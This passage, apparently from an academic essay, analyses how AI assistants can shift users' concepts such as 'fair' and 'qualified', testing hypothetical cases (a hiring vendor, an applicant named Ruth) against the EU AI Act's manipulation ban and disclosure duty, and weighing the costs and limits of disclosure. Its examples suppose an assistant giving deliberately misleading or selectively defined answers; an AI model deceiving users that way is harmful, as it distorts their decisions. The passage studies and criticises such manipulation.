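3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
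4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

The vendor's campaign could meet the first three conditions, since the vendor chose a misleading answer on purpose and Ruth missed her deadline because she misunderstood it. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what she lost. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests, so her loss might qualify if a review would have won her the job, but probably not if she would have failed the review. Dana's decision to suspend Viktor from a tennis club is also unlikely to reach the threshold. If an assistant acquired its usage by accident, the word "purposefully" would be a further obstacle, although an unintended effect can meet the second condition.

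The ban is even harder to apply to a change in someone's concept, because such a change is not itself a decision. Suppose thousands of applicants gradually come to think of fairness only as equal treatment of the qualified. The ban would apply only if this led them to make particular decisions with seriously harmful results, and a regulator would have to trace those decisions to the assistant's answers. The preamble does allow for harm that accumulates over time, which would help the regulator's case if many members of group B had failed to challenge rejections. But if the main result was that voters stopped asking about selection rates, it would be hard to identify anyone who had suffered significant harm. Queloz and Bieber's democratic argument is largely about losses of this kind.

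An AI notice satisfies the chatbot duty in Article 50 but is no defence to a charge of deception under Article 5, since Ruth's mistake was not about whether she was talking to a machine. That charge would be hard to sustain if the answer gave her both verdicts.

### The costs of disclosure

People can't benefit from a disclosure they don't read. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their disclosure on the screen for at least ten seconds before participants could continue, and repeated its main point in a banner throughout the conversation. Few companies would do this voluntarily. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) complain that the usual way to make online defaults transparent is to saturate people with convoluted legal information. A vendor would be doing the same if it published its definition of "fair" on page 30 of a policy document.

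Including the disclosure in every answer solves this problem but makes the answers longer. "Yes, the tool is fair" is five words, while the version with reasons and both verdicts is about 80. If Dana's assistant did the same for "harm", "bullying", "consent" and "respect", a two-line summary would become a page of definitions, and she would soon stop reading them.

People often simplify for one another without asking permission. Kitsik mentions Fabien Medvecky's example of someone who rounds to the nearest minute when telling you the time. Nobody could reasonably feel that this violated their control over their own thinking. Likewise, an assistant needs to define a word only when its likely senses lead to different conclusions about the case and it matters which one the user means. If each group had contained 50 qualified applicants, the tool would have selected 40 people from each and been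 fair by both standards, so Ruth would not have needed a definition.

This rule also limits the slow change that comes from repeated use. People cannot learn the difference between the two senses from cases that fit both or neither, so the assistant can safely leave those cases unexplained. But the rule depends on the assistant's knowledge of the rival senses, and the assistant may overlook one that matters to a particular user.

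Even the fullest answer can mislead. Suppose the vendor counts applicants as qualified only if they have worked in the industry for two years, and the industry hired hardly anyone from group B until recently. The 80% figures are accurate by that definition. But Ruth will probably take "qualified" to mean able to do the job, especially since the vendor's stated reason is to protect "people who can do the job". The assistant has explained what it means by "fair" using another word whose special meaning it hasn't disclosed. It can define that word too, but it can't define every word it uses. The vendor might also leave out evidence that it expects applicants to find important, as a rational manipulator does.

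Openness can itself persuade people. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues found that people were more likely to go along with a digital default if its designers volunteered information about it. People have some reason to respond this way if candour is a sign that the designers are honest. But a vendor that knew this could use a frank tone to get applicants to trust a standard they had not examined.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that a company may misreport its own aims, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could test disclosed definitions by giving the assistant invented cases and checking whether it applied "fair" and "qualified" as disclosed. That would make the disclosure more reliable, but transparency is only one of the three checks that Queloz and Bieber propose, alongside a restricted domain and accountability. If nobody can overrule or replace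 the hiring panel, Ruth may know exactly what it means by "fair" and have a good argument against that definition, but still be unable to get it changed.
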